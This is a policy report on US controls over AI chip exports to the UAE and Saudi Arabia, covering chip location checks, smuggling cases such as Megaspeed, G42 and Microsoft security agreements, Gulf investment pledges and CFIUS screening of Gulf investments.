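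Private companies handle much of the daily security. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that she had visited a data center in the UAE and seen "robust security controls". She said that many such sites bar Chinese nationals from entering, and that American cloud companies were operating about 80% of the computing capacity then going to the country. She also said the Commerce Department needed to be able to check these controls itself, because the United States is unlikely to get the chips back soon once they have left.

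### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip could also report where it is. In the best-known method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to make the trip twice, so:

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

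If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China, whose nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot get a reply from a distant chip faster than the signal can travel.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat location verification by having a machine in Abu Dhabi respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip without an outside connection can't respond, so BIS would have to decide how many missed checks to allow. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip over the network.

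Location checks are available but not routine. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that reports where customers' chips are. The July 2026 rule does not require location reporting from approved UAE buyers, although G42 has promised its own monitoring system. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that inspections, perhaps combined with location tracking, could manage chip smuggling "pretty well". She was more worried that Chinese customers would use the chips through the cloud, possibly hiding behind shell companies.

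### Penalties

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Effect or maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, suspension or revocation of a license | BIS | Stops the shipments that the license would have covered |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | Tells an exporter that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer |
| Entity List | Interagency committee chaired by Commerce | Requires a license for specified goods, which BIS usually presumes it will deny |
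| Denial order | BIS | Bars a person or company from taking part in exports covered by the EAR |
| Civil penalty | BIS | Per violation, about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher |
| Criminal penalty | A federal court | Up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |

For AI chips, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. If each chip sells for $40,000, including its share of the server, an illegal sale of 10,000 chips would be worth $400 million and could bring a civil penalty of up to $800 million. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant broke the law willfully.

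Fines work best against companies with American assets. A Gulf trading company might not pay, and prosecutors would need to get its managers into a US court. Losing access to American chips is a more serious threat to a company like G42, and BIS can cut off that access without a trial.

The US usually enforces the rules by adding companies to the Entity List. The interagency committee that decides on listings needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so any one department on the committee can keep it on the list.

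The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added three companies with Emirati addresses to the Entity List in September and October 2025. The September rule and BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) give the reasons.

| Company | Added | BIS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| HAS General Trading | September 2025 | Exported or tried to export controlled American goods to Iran and Russia through the UAE |
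| Smart Mail Services (also listed under Iran) | September 2025 | Helped a smuggling network whose leader the Treasury had sanctioned for supporting Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| Royal Impact Trading | October 2025 | Diverted American goods to Iran, including chemical manufacturing equipment |

BIS did not mention AI chips or China in any of these cases. But the cases show that smugglers have used Emirati companies to move other controlled goods, so the worry about chip smuggling has some basis. Still, a trader who can ship a crate of equipment across the Gulf to Iran cannot necessarily move two-ton server racks to China.

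A listed company can also trade through a subsidiary. In autumn 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies. That November, it suspended this rule for a year under a trade truce with China. The rule applies again unless BIS has extended the suspension.

### What is known about smuggling to China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to infer the total from press reports and other indirect evidence. The estimate predates the Gulf approvals and most shipments of the GB300.

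The proven cases are much smaller. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said the owner and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which would be a few thousand chips.

A larger case is still before the courts. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Shuwei Shao with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse him of working with Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, whom they had already charged in March, and others. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the earlier allegations concerned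 computers made by the American company Super Micro.

*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, nearly twice what Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025. Prosecutors have not yet proved the charges, and the $2.5 billion is not the value of chips known to have reached China.

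Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He and Nvidia had long denied such smuggling, and he did not confirm its scale.

No comparable case is public for the Gulf, though American officials have repeatedly raised G42's past ties to China. At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November 2026 rule singled out five countries as diversion risks, none of them in the Gulf. The Gulf states' omission is weak evidence in their favor,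 since BIS already required licenses for them and had no need to add them. Few large shipments had reached G42 or Humain by mid-2026, so there have also been fewer chips to divert.

### What the Megaspeed affair showed

Megaspeed, the company at the center of the November 2026 scandal, is based in Singapore. The indictment concerns servers that the Justice Department alleges were diverted "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it has cooperated with BIS and hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

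There were early warning signs about Megaspeed. Its assets grew about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore's corporate records. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether the company diverted chips. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June.

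Nvidia itself decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter. If that is right, the government investigated a buyer of billions of dollars' worth of chips without using either of its quickest ways to stop the sales. The Commerce Department may have wanted to avoid alerting the suspects. But it also resisted adding Megaspeed to the Entity List long after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained.

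Nvidia's own checks also look weak. In an interview with House committees on December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not recall or did not know what due diligence the company had done on Megaspeed, according to the committees' Republican majority. This matters in the Gulf because BIS relies on Nvidia to vet buyers there.

Huang lost his post for eleven days in November because of the scandal. Trump welcomed his return and said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but urged Nvidia to continue investigating its export compliance internally (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Scott has since asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS has issued since January 2025, which would show how often BIS has used this power. His committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick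 if he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### BIS's resources and the case for large data centers

BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2025, and somewhat more for 2026, to write rules, process licenses and enforce controls on everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. One company, Megaspeed, spent about 25 times the 2025 budget on Nvidia chips in roughly two years. In recent years, BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. The one in the UAE also has to watch for goods going to Iran and Russia.

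*Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026, CSIS) reports that the Commerce Department is now emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. More investigations should help, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also needs exporters to understand the rules and report suspicious customers, and they may report less if BIS has less contact with them.

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that a few huge data centers are easier to monitor than many small buyers. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar during the May 2025 deals, said that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with chip diversion.

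Inspectors can check chips more easily at one large site than across many small buyers. The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 would fill about 486 racks. If 24 of those racks (5%) were missing, an inspector who checked 56 rack positions at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. One person could do that in a day or two at a single site. If 486 companies had bought one rack each, the same check would mean visiting 56 companies.

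Small losses are harder to find. If only five racks were missing, the inspector would have to check about 220 positions for the same 95% chance of finding a gap. Those racks would hold 360 chips, with nearly twice the computing power that a data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license. At a 5-gigawatt campus with roughly 23,000 to 35,000 racks, the inspector would have to check almost half of them to have the same chance of finding five missing. A full electronic inventory would be more practical, but BIS would have to trust the operator's system or test it.

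The argument also depends on the chips staying in one place and BIS having access to them. Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the country, as the UAE has considered, would slow inspections. Counting racks does not show who is using them, and a few hundred chips rented to a Chinese customer are easier to overlook in a very large data center.

Punishing a large operator is also harder than catching it. BIS put Royal Impact Trading on the Entity List with almost no diplomatic consequences. Listing G42 would disrupt Stargate UAE, hurt the project's American partners and anger the UAE government, which hosts US troops. BIS could respond more mildly by letting G42's license-free access expire in April 2027 or by attaching new conditions to it, but only if BIS finds a breach before then.

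## Security agreements and the investment terms attached to them

Security agreements set conditions on the company or country that receives American chips, whereas an export license covers particular chips. The conditions concern the recipient's ownership, employees, equipment suppliers, customers and data handling. Since 2024, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and G42 have made promises of this kind in return for American technology, and the two governments have also promised to invest in the United States. None of the four main agreements appears to be public in full, and only one, a contract between two companies, is clearly binding.

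| Agreement | Date | Parties | Legal force | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement | April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | Binding on the two companies | The companies' summaries |
| May 2025 framework, officially the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" | May 15, 2025 | US and UAE governments | Unclear, probably a political commitment | A four-paragraph statement and a White House fact sheet |
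| Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership | November 2025 | US and Saudi governments | Probably not binding | One sentence from the White House and a Saudi summary |
| Assurance compute framework | February 2026 | G42 alone | Voluntary | G42's announcement |

### Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

Microsoft and G42 made the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement alongside Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment. Microsoft (2025) describes it as a binding framework that the companies wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Despite the agreement's name, no government is a party to it. Both companies must at least match US standards for securing their sites and networks, controlling exports and transfers of technology, protecting data, using AI responsibly and carrying out "know your customer" checks, which banks use to find out who is really behind an account.

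G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). These terms may matter as much as the written standards, because a company that runs its main systems on Microsoft's servers has less need for Chinese ones, and a director can question management in a way that few outside inspectors can.

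The Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a New York Times report cited in GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. In 2023, the CIA had sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the United States could trust G42, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026. He examined the company's managers, technology partners and security practices, and Emirati officials gradually came to learn through him what changes Washington wanted. G42 then replaced Chinese technology and accepted further security requirements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarizes the Journal's report. Microsoft also consulted members of both parties in Congress and revised the draft deal in response.

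### The May 2025 framework

The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is very short. In it, the United States undertakes to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which must meet "robust US security standards". The two governments also promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published the same text, which does not mention chip numbers, Chinese equipment or customers.

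The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) includes two more promises by the UAE. It committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. Hussain notes that the UAE already has the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods.

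Other terms are known only from officials' remarks and press reports. According to Sun (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer "American-managed cloud services" throughout the region. The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). An earlier plan, before Trump's trip, was for about 100,000 chips a year in total. Some officials thought that the United States had gained too little for the increase, particularly on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail.

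The working group held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, chaired it, and Commerce, Energy, Defense and the Treasury took part. The American side called its commitments "ironclad" and said they included continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to the State Department's account in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*. The Emirati side said it wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards while keeping its "sovereign decision-making". The two sides agreed to continue technical talks on export controls and investment screening, so they had probably not settled the details yet.

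### The November 2025 partnership with Saudi Arabia

Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced an AI memorandum of understanding on November 18, 2025. It gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). The White House had no further details to give when a reporter asked, according to Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia Commit to New AI Agreement*.

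The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership". The partnership may be the same document under another name. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025), which relies on the Saudi state news agency, says it covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, data centers, Saudi technical skills and investment. The Saudi account emphasizes the kingdom's land, energy and location, while the White House emphasizes protecting the technology.

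Neither account includes any rule on Chinese suppliers, customers or inspections. The conditions Commerce attached to Humain's chip approval the same day probably constrain the company more than the partnership does.

### G42's 2026 framework

G42 announced its plan for an assurance compute framework on February 23, 2026, and says it has two main parts. One is the Regulated Technology Environment, a secured set of computing systems in which G42 will run the chips. The other is a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and what G42's customers use them for.

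G42 also plans to track use cryptographically, token by token, though it did not explain how. The system would presumably record how many tokens each customer's work involved, in a form that G42 could not alter later. Inspectors could then compare the total with the chips' capacity. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, could in theory process 10 million tokens a second with a 500-billion-parameter model. If the record showed only 6 million, the chips might have been partly idle, or someone might have used them without the use being recorded. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as electricity use, to tell which.

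The next day, Helberg told a House committee that the announcement was "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis", according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. G42 hopes companies elsewhere will copy it, especially in the countries of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that the UAE joined in January 2026.

It is hard to tell how much of this exists. In November 2025, G42 said the Regulated Technology Environment was approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. In March, the State Department described the environment as "already operational" and said both governments regarded it as a "gold-standard" framework.

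The status of the common operating picture is less certain. In its November release, G42 described it as something the two countries had already developed, but the February announcement described it as a plan. In March, the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy now says in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* that G42 is "piloting" it. G42 may have used the phrase more loosely in November. Still, there appears to be no public evidence that American officials can see the data yet.

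### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

The United States does not appear to have published a comparable AI security agreement with any of these four countries. In November 2026, Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration with the UAE, the United States and seven other countries. The declaration aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman or Saudi Arabia among the signatories.

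The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). So a Qatari company that wants chips still needs BIS to approve its license application.

### The security measures and who checks them

| Measure | Who has promised it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Chinese equipment | G42 | US intelligence officers reportedly looked into it before the Microsoft deal; no regular public check |
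| Separating American chips from other systems | G42 | G42, with guidance from both governments |
| Screening staff | G42 | G42 |
| Checking customers | Microsoft and G42 | The companies; BIS also licenses large rentals to Chinese companies |
| American operation of most of the capacity | The UAE, according to US officials | Commerce, where the chips need a license |
| Audits | Microsoft and G42 | Not disclosed |

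American officials worried that suppliers of G42's Chinese telecommunications equipment might use it to gain access to connected systems. The Microsoft deal depended in large part on G42's promise to unwind its ties with Huawei. An inspector can confirm that a data center contains no Huawei equipment, but checking every company in which G42 or its owners have a stake would be harder.

In the Regulated Technology Environment, G42 keeps American chips apart from its other systems, restricts who can enter the rooms or log in, and records what they do. Employees elsewhere in the company should therefore be unable to reach the chips, even over the internal network. G42 says the controls follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, but this does not establish that an independent assessor has tested them.

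Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that customer checks must be more than "an on-paper regime". At the time, even American data centers did not have to investigate in depth who was using their chips, and she thought good checks would be harder to ensure abroad. She pointed out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had unknowingly made AI chips for Huawei because a shell company placed the order.

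David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. If G42 received a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, the American companies would get 400,000. The Commerce Department could enforce that split while it licensed every shipment. But the July 2026 rule lets G42 import as many chips as it can buy and does not mention a split, so the balance now depends on what each company orders.

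**Audits.** Microsoft says that it and G42 built their compliance system on "industry best practices and auditing standards", but it does not name an auditor or publish results. In Saudi Arabia, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) has an outside security consultant for the GPU section of its Shaheen III supercomputer, a team at Alvarez & Marsal approved by the Commerce Department. The firm's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that some members of the team helped design G42's Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm. Few people seem to have this expertise, so a Gulf company may struggle to find an auditor who did not help build the system being audited.

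Hussain proposes making chip trackers a formal part of the US-UAE agreement and having the UAE report on the chips after each shipment. The United States could then base the size of later shipments on how well the UAE has complied. This would suit a buyer that orders chips every year, but Washington would have to be willing to cut the next shipment when a report was late or wrong.

### What the Gulf states have pledged

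In March 2025, the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which is more than two years of its economic output. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion in November. The White House announced $1.2 trillion from Qatar in May 2025.

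These totals include more than investment in the United States. When Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the White House announced $200 billion in new deals with the UAE. One was a purchase, Etihad Airways' $14.5 billion order for Boeing aircraft. Another was a $60 billion oil and gas partnership between American companies and Abu Dhabi's national oil company, apparently for production in the UAE. Of the examples with a stated price, only a $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma is plainly an Emirati investment in America.

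The promise to match data centers is more specific, but officials have described it in two ways. In the White House version, the UAE would match size and power, helping to build at least one gigawatt of data centers in the United States for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. At the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion. In the version Bloomberg reported, the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments with investment, dollar for dollar. Importing 500,000 chips a year at an assumed $40,000 each would require $20 billion of investment a year.

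The White House version also does not specify what counts as a match. MGX planned to put about $7 billion into the American Stargate project, or 1.4% of the $500 billion total announced by the project's partners. If the UAE may count the full size of every data center it helps to finance, a few such stakes would match the Abu Dhabi campus for little money, but it will have to spend much more if it may count only its own share.

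### What they have paid

Nobody has published a reliable total for the UAE's investment so far. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the UAE had not broken its pledge down into specific projects. At the March 2026 working group meeting, the UAE reaffirmed the $1.4 trillion commitment despite the war. The State Department said Emirati companies and funds were "already deploying significant capital" into American digital infrastructure, but gave no figure. At an even pace of $140 billion a year, the UAE would have invested about $245 billion by early December 2026.

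Official figures for the UAE's existing investments in the United States are hard to reconcile. The White House's May 2025 fact sheet put the UAE's direct investment at $35 billion in 2023, while BIS's July 2026 rule put the figure at over $1 trillion. The UAE can hardly have bought or built enough American businesses in between to explain the difference. BIS may have included pledges, or the American shares and bonds that sovereign wealth funds own, which statisticians do not normally count as direct investment.

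The known AI investments are much smaller than the pledges. Besides Stargate, they include MGX's part in the $30 billion venture with Microsoft and BlackRock, and Emirati stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Hussain also reports that MGX was raising money from outside investors and expected to reach $25 billion. It is unclear whether the UAE would count that money toward its pledge.

There is even less public evidence for Saudi Arabia. The White House has not published a breakdown of the almost $1 trillion, and the kingdom has been cutting its spending while Humain looks for outside capital.

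American money has also gone to the Gulf. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 and stressed that this was "not money raised in the UAE".

### Whether Commerce held back licenses

Commerce seems to have delayed chip licenses until the UAE made firmer investment plans. In early October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick had insisted the Emiratis finalize their investments in the United States before he approved the chips, according to investingLive's *Nvidia's UAE chip deal stalls over US investment demands and China concerns* (2025). The delay had frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several administration officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*.

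About a week later, Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE. A US official told Bloomberg that the approval followed "concrete plans" for an equal amount of Emirati investment, but would not give the amount. The licenses went only to American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Bloomberg's sources said later licenses would depend partly on how the investment plans developed. G42 received its approval on November 19. In a statement that day, the UAE's ambassador presented the chip exports and Emirati investment in American data centers as parts of one long-term strategy (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

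Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials, but they are consistent, and the official who spoke to Bloomberg had no obvious reason to invent the link. They show that Commerce wanted investment plans, but not that any money had to arrive first.

The Journal reported that concern about the UAE's ties to China also contributed to the delay. Microsoft, which says it was the first company to obtain such licenses under Trump, attributes its September 2025 approval to "updated and stringent technology safeguards" and does not mention Emirati investment. Commerce may have required both safeguards and investment, or it may have treated Microsoft differently because the company already had a long record in the UAE.

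Commerce lost much of this leverage in July 2026, when G42 stopped needing licenses, but it could ask for evidence of investment before renewing G42's approval in April 2027.

### Whether the promises are binding

A security promise is easiest to enforce when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes it a condition of an export license, because breaking it then violates the Export Administration Regulations. BIS did this for G42 and Humain in November 2025, and the Commerce Department said BIS would monitor the two companies' compliance "on an ongoing basis". Security promises covering G42's license-free imports are harder to enforce because they are not license conditions.

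The 2024 agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. If G42 broke it, Microsoft could presumably seek the remedies in the contract, which the companies have not disclosed. The US government is not a party and probably could not sue, but it could refuse Microsoft's next license, which gives Microsoft a reason to watch G42 closely. However, Microsoft owns part of G42 and would lose money if it reported a breach that led to G42 losing its chips.

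The agreements between governments are legally weaker. A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions without creating legal duties, although its wording can change that. The administration did not submit the May 2025 framework to the Senate as a treaty. A president can make a binding agreement without the Senate, but the published statement has no terms on breach, disputes or withdrawal. The "ironclad" commitment is political, and a later president could abandon it.

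Washington can still delay licenses or take away the UAE's favored status if the country invests too little or lets Chinese companies use the chips. The UAE can slow its investments if Washington withholds chips. Smaller disputes seem to go through diplomats. Helberg told Congress that when the United States raised concerns about particular transactions with China, the UAE had "worked to address those concerns".

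The timing favors the UAE at first, because chips can arrive within months and the United States would struggle to get them back, while the investment pledge runs for ten years. But AI chips age quickly, so a company that wants the newest ones every year or two has to keep the US government satisfied. The United States therefore keeps some leverage for as long as it controls the next generation of chips.

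### The ban on license fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (U.S. Code, 2023). If the Commerce Department approves chip exports only after the buyer's government promises to invest, it is arguably charging for the license.

The same question of legal authority arose over China after the administration arranged in August 2025 to take a share of the revenue from certain chip sales there. Thea Kendler, a former BIS official, called the authority "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

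For Nvidia's H200, the administration instead collects the money through a 25% import tariff, charged when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan for a security review before going to China (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a separate law on imports that threaten national security. This may be a way to take the payment without breaking the ban on fees, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

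The Gulf arrangement looks easier to defend than either method used for China. A fee normally means a payment that the payer does not get back, but the UAE pays nothing to the US government and owns whatever it buys. The counterargument is that "in connection with" is broad, and that a compulsory investment can still cost the investor money if it would have earned more elsewhere. That argument would be stronger if Commerce had told a particular applicant that its license depended on a particular investment, but no document showing this is public.

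A court may never decide the question. The Act exempts BIS's licensing decisions from the usual judicial review. Nvidia, its customers and G42 have the best claim, but they will all need Commerce's approval again, which gives them a reason not to sue.

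## How Gulf investments in US technology are screened

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review a Gulf fund's purchase of all or part of an American company, set conditions on it and ask the President to block it. CFIUS covers any deal that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business. It also covers smaller stakes in sensitive companies if they give the buyer a board seat, access to technical information or a say in certain decisions. A small shareholding without such rights may not need review, however much it costs.

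### What an investor can gain

An investment can give a Gulf company access to technology that export rules restrict. A shareholder who sees a chip designer's unreleased work could learn how to make a product that the designer would need a license to export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign investor can itself require an export license, but BIS would struggle to monitor what a company shares with its directors. A director appointed by the investor can also argue for building the next data center in Abu Dhabi, or for serving Gulf customers first when chips are scarce.

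American data centers raise a separate concern because, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), they hold concentrated sensitive data and controlled chips, and attackers could manipulate the control systems they depend on.

Investors can also gain influence without any formal rights. In July 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He warned that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give the investors "soft power". CFIUS's rules depend largely on an investor's rights, so they are poorly suited to addressing this kind of influence.

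### Which deals CFIUS covers

Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets or appointing its managers. It does not require a fixed percentage of ownership, and a large minority shareholder can have it. Some ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as the power to block changes to the existing rights of their class of shares, do not amount to control, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

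Since 2020, CFIUS has also covered some investments that bring no control. The American company must work with critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data, and the investor must gain at least one of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe board meetings
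- involvement in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

In an example from the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, a foreign company buys 4% of an American manufacturer of critical technology and may send an observer to board meetings. CFIUS has authority over that investment because of the observer, since a 4% stake alone would normally not be covered. Access to the company's financial results would not by itself bring an investment under CFIUS, because they do not count as technical information.

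Chip designers clearly work with critical technologies, which the rules define mainly by export control lists. AI developers are harder to classify. The AI Diffusion Rule added the parameters of the most powerful closed models to those lists, but BIS never enforced it. A developer might still qualify if it holds certain sensitive data on more than a million people.

### When the parties must file

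Most filings are voluntary. The parties must file at least 30 days before completing a deal if it meets either of two tests.

The parties to a deal must file if a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive American company. The stakes of a country's national and regional governments are added together, so the test covers a fund owned by the emirate of Abu Dhabi as well as one owned by the UAE's federal government.

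For indirect holdings, the eCFR's *Substantial interest* treats a parent company as owning 100% of its subsidiary. If a government owns 75% of a company that is the investor's parent with a 51% stake, the government's share of the investor is 75%. If the company owns 49% of the investor and is not its parent, the government's share is 75% × 49%, or 36.75%, which does not meet the test. Humain meets the government-ownership half of the test because Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns 51% of it.

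The parties must also file with CFIUS if the American company would need a license to export its critical technology to the investor, or to anyone holding at least 25% of the investor. This requirement applies to a stake of any size, as long as CFIUS has jurisdiction over the deal.

Suppose PIF is considering an investment in an American designer of advanced AI chips:

| Investment | Does CFIUS cover it? | Must the parties file? |
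|---|---|---|
| 4%, with no special rights | Normally no | No |
| 4%, with a board observer | Yes | Yes, because of the technology |
| 30%, with a board seat | Yes | Yes, on both tests |
| The whole company | Yes | Yes, on both tests |
| Money in an American-run fund that buys 10%, with no access or say for PIF | Normally no | No |

The last row matters because Gulf funds invest much of their money in American venture capital and private equity funds. If the manager is American and runs the fund alone, CFIUS looks mainly at the manager. But in another of the regulation's examples, a foreign investor in such a fund must file for its own indirect stake because it gains access to a company's technical information.

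The July 2026 export rule reduced the filing burden for some Emirati investors. According to Latham & Watkins, most license exceptions don't count under the technology test, but Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) and the exception for unrestricted technology and software do, and the July rule widened both for the UAE. Egan and colleagues expect companies on the list of approved buyers to have fewer mandatory filings. G42 cannot use STA, so it will probably benefit less than the UAE government. MGX is not on the list. The rule did not change the government ownership test.

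A party that skips a mandatory filing risks a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. CFIUS formally found this violation twice in 2025.

### The review step by step

The parties choose between a short filing, called a declaration, and a long one, called a notice. The CFIUS annual report for 2025 describes the procedure:

1. **Declaration, 30 days.** CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short filing. It cleared 92 of the 140 declarations in 2025 and asked for a notice in 36 cases.
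2. **Notice, 45 days.** The member departments, which include State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, review the deal.
3. **Investigation, up to 45 more days.** CFIUS takes this step if it needs longer. Deals that would give a foreign government control go to investigation unless CFIUS first determines that they will not harm national security. In extraordinary circumstances, CFIUS can add another 15 days.
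4. **President, 15 days.** If CFIUS finds a risk that it cannot resolve, it can refer the deal to the President, who may prohibit it or order the buyer to sell. He must announce the decision publicly.

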